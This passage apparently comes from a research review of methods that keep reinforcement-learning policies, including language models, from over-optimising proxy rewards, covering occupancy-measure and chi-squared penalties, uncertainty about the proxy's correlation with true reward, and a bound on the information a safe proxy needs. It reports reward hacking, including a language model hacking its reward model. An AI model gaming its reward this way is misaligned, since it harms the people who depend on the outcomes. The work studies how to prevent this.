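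Most of the advantage over the usual KL penalty came from penalising the occupancy measure. In the glucose task, giving slightly less insulin each time changes the actions only a little, but over many steps it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The choice between KL and chi-squared divergence mattered less. On the pandemic task, a KL penalty on the situations alone scored −10.24, better than any chi-squared penalty. For the language model, the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 between runs with the KL penalty.

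Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train the language model on its "true" reward because they found that, with enough optimisation, it could be hacked too.

### The unknown correlation

These results probably overstate what developers could achieve, because the table uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. Developers without access to the true reward would have to set the penalty strength from an estimate of r.

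Overestimating r can make a policy seem better than the reference when it is worse. With p = 1, χ² = 1.1 and an assumed r of 0.5, the guaranteed gain is 0.23 standard deviations. If r is actually 0.2, the same policy may be 0.11 standard deviations worse than the reference. Developers can estimate r by asking people to judge a sample of the reference policy's answers, but any mistakes the judges make will affect the estimate. The estimate also applies only to those answers, and after training, the correlation on the new policy's answers may be much lower or even negative, as happened when Laidlaw and colleagues optimised the proxies without a penalty.

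Measuring again after a short step would allow a new bound at the new policy. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of a similar approach, retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons at k points along the way. If α and β stay the same and the distances are additive, the final gold score in reinforcement learning rises by βd ln k. However, each round requires new judgements.

Liu and colleagues respond to the uncertainty by considering every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of these rewards, and they derive the 2026 form from this objective. They also make more frequent updates to the network that estimates L. They found that the original implementation trained this network too little, so the resulting policies still visited situations that the reference policy never visits, where the bound gives no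 protection.

They report higher worst-case rewards than the earlier method in all the environments, which is unsurprising because they trained for worst-case reward. In a more independent test, they drew 1,000 possible reward functions at each of several correlations. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, the new method had higher average rewards and less variation over a wide range of correlations. On the language model, an ensemble of reward models improved the true reward only slightly and had a lower worst-case reward than the new method.

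But r remains an input. Liu and colleagues tried several values of r and kept the one with the best worst-case reward. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. This method tunes r without using the true reward, but it doesn't estimate the actual correlation. If the actual correlation is lower than the chosen r, the true reward lies outside the set and the guarantee fails.

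### How much information a safe reward needs

A more accurate proxy would reduce the need for a penalty. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how accurate it must be if nothing restrains the agent. Their agent knows its environment and chooses the policy that maximises a fixed proxy. For its expected true reward to reach a safety threshold V, the proxy must contain at least

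D/a

bits of information about the true reward. Here a is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that does so with probability v, where v is slightly above the value of optimising a proxy unrelated to what people want.

If V = 0.5, v = 0.001 and a is one in a million, D is about 4 bits and the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A comparison between two answers provides at most one bit, so the proxy would need at least 4 million comparisons, 40 times as many as Gao and colleagues generated. Marklund and colleagues think realistic figures are far larger. A coding agent's outcome is a whole history of prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to describe. The proxy would also have to cover millions or billions of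 alternatives, because most outcomes turn out to be unattainable.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions:

- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing about another.
- The true reward is independent of what the agent can attain.
- The proxy judges only outcomes, not actions, and doesn't change during use.

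The first assumption is the least realistic, because someone who knows that one blackout is bad can infer that most others are bad. Marklund and colleagues relax it by grouping outcomes, with the same reward throughout each group and independent rewards between groups. The formula stays the same, but *a* becomes the chance of attaining some outcome in a group. They argue that this chance may still be tiny, but they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If a group contains many ways of keeping the power on, a capable agent can probably find one, and much less information is then required.

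The theorem also doesn't cover an agent kept near a safe policy by a penalty. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any positive amount of information, optimising some proxy to some strength gives a better expected result than the best policy chosen without information. This requires that some of the equally good uninformed policies turn out better than others. They call the result "Goldilocks' Law", but it doesn't identify the proxy or the strength.

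Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation because they can't locate the breaking point in advance. Gao and colleagues' formula did predict gold scores far beyond the range they had used to choose it. But they had a gold model that could score as many answers as they needed. Developers who could score answers on the true reward as freely could optimise that reward directly.
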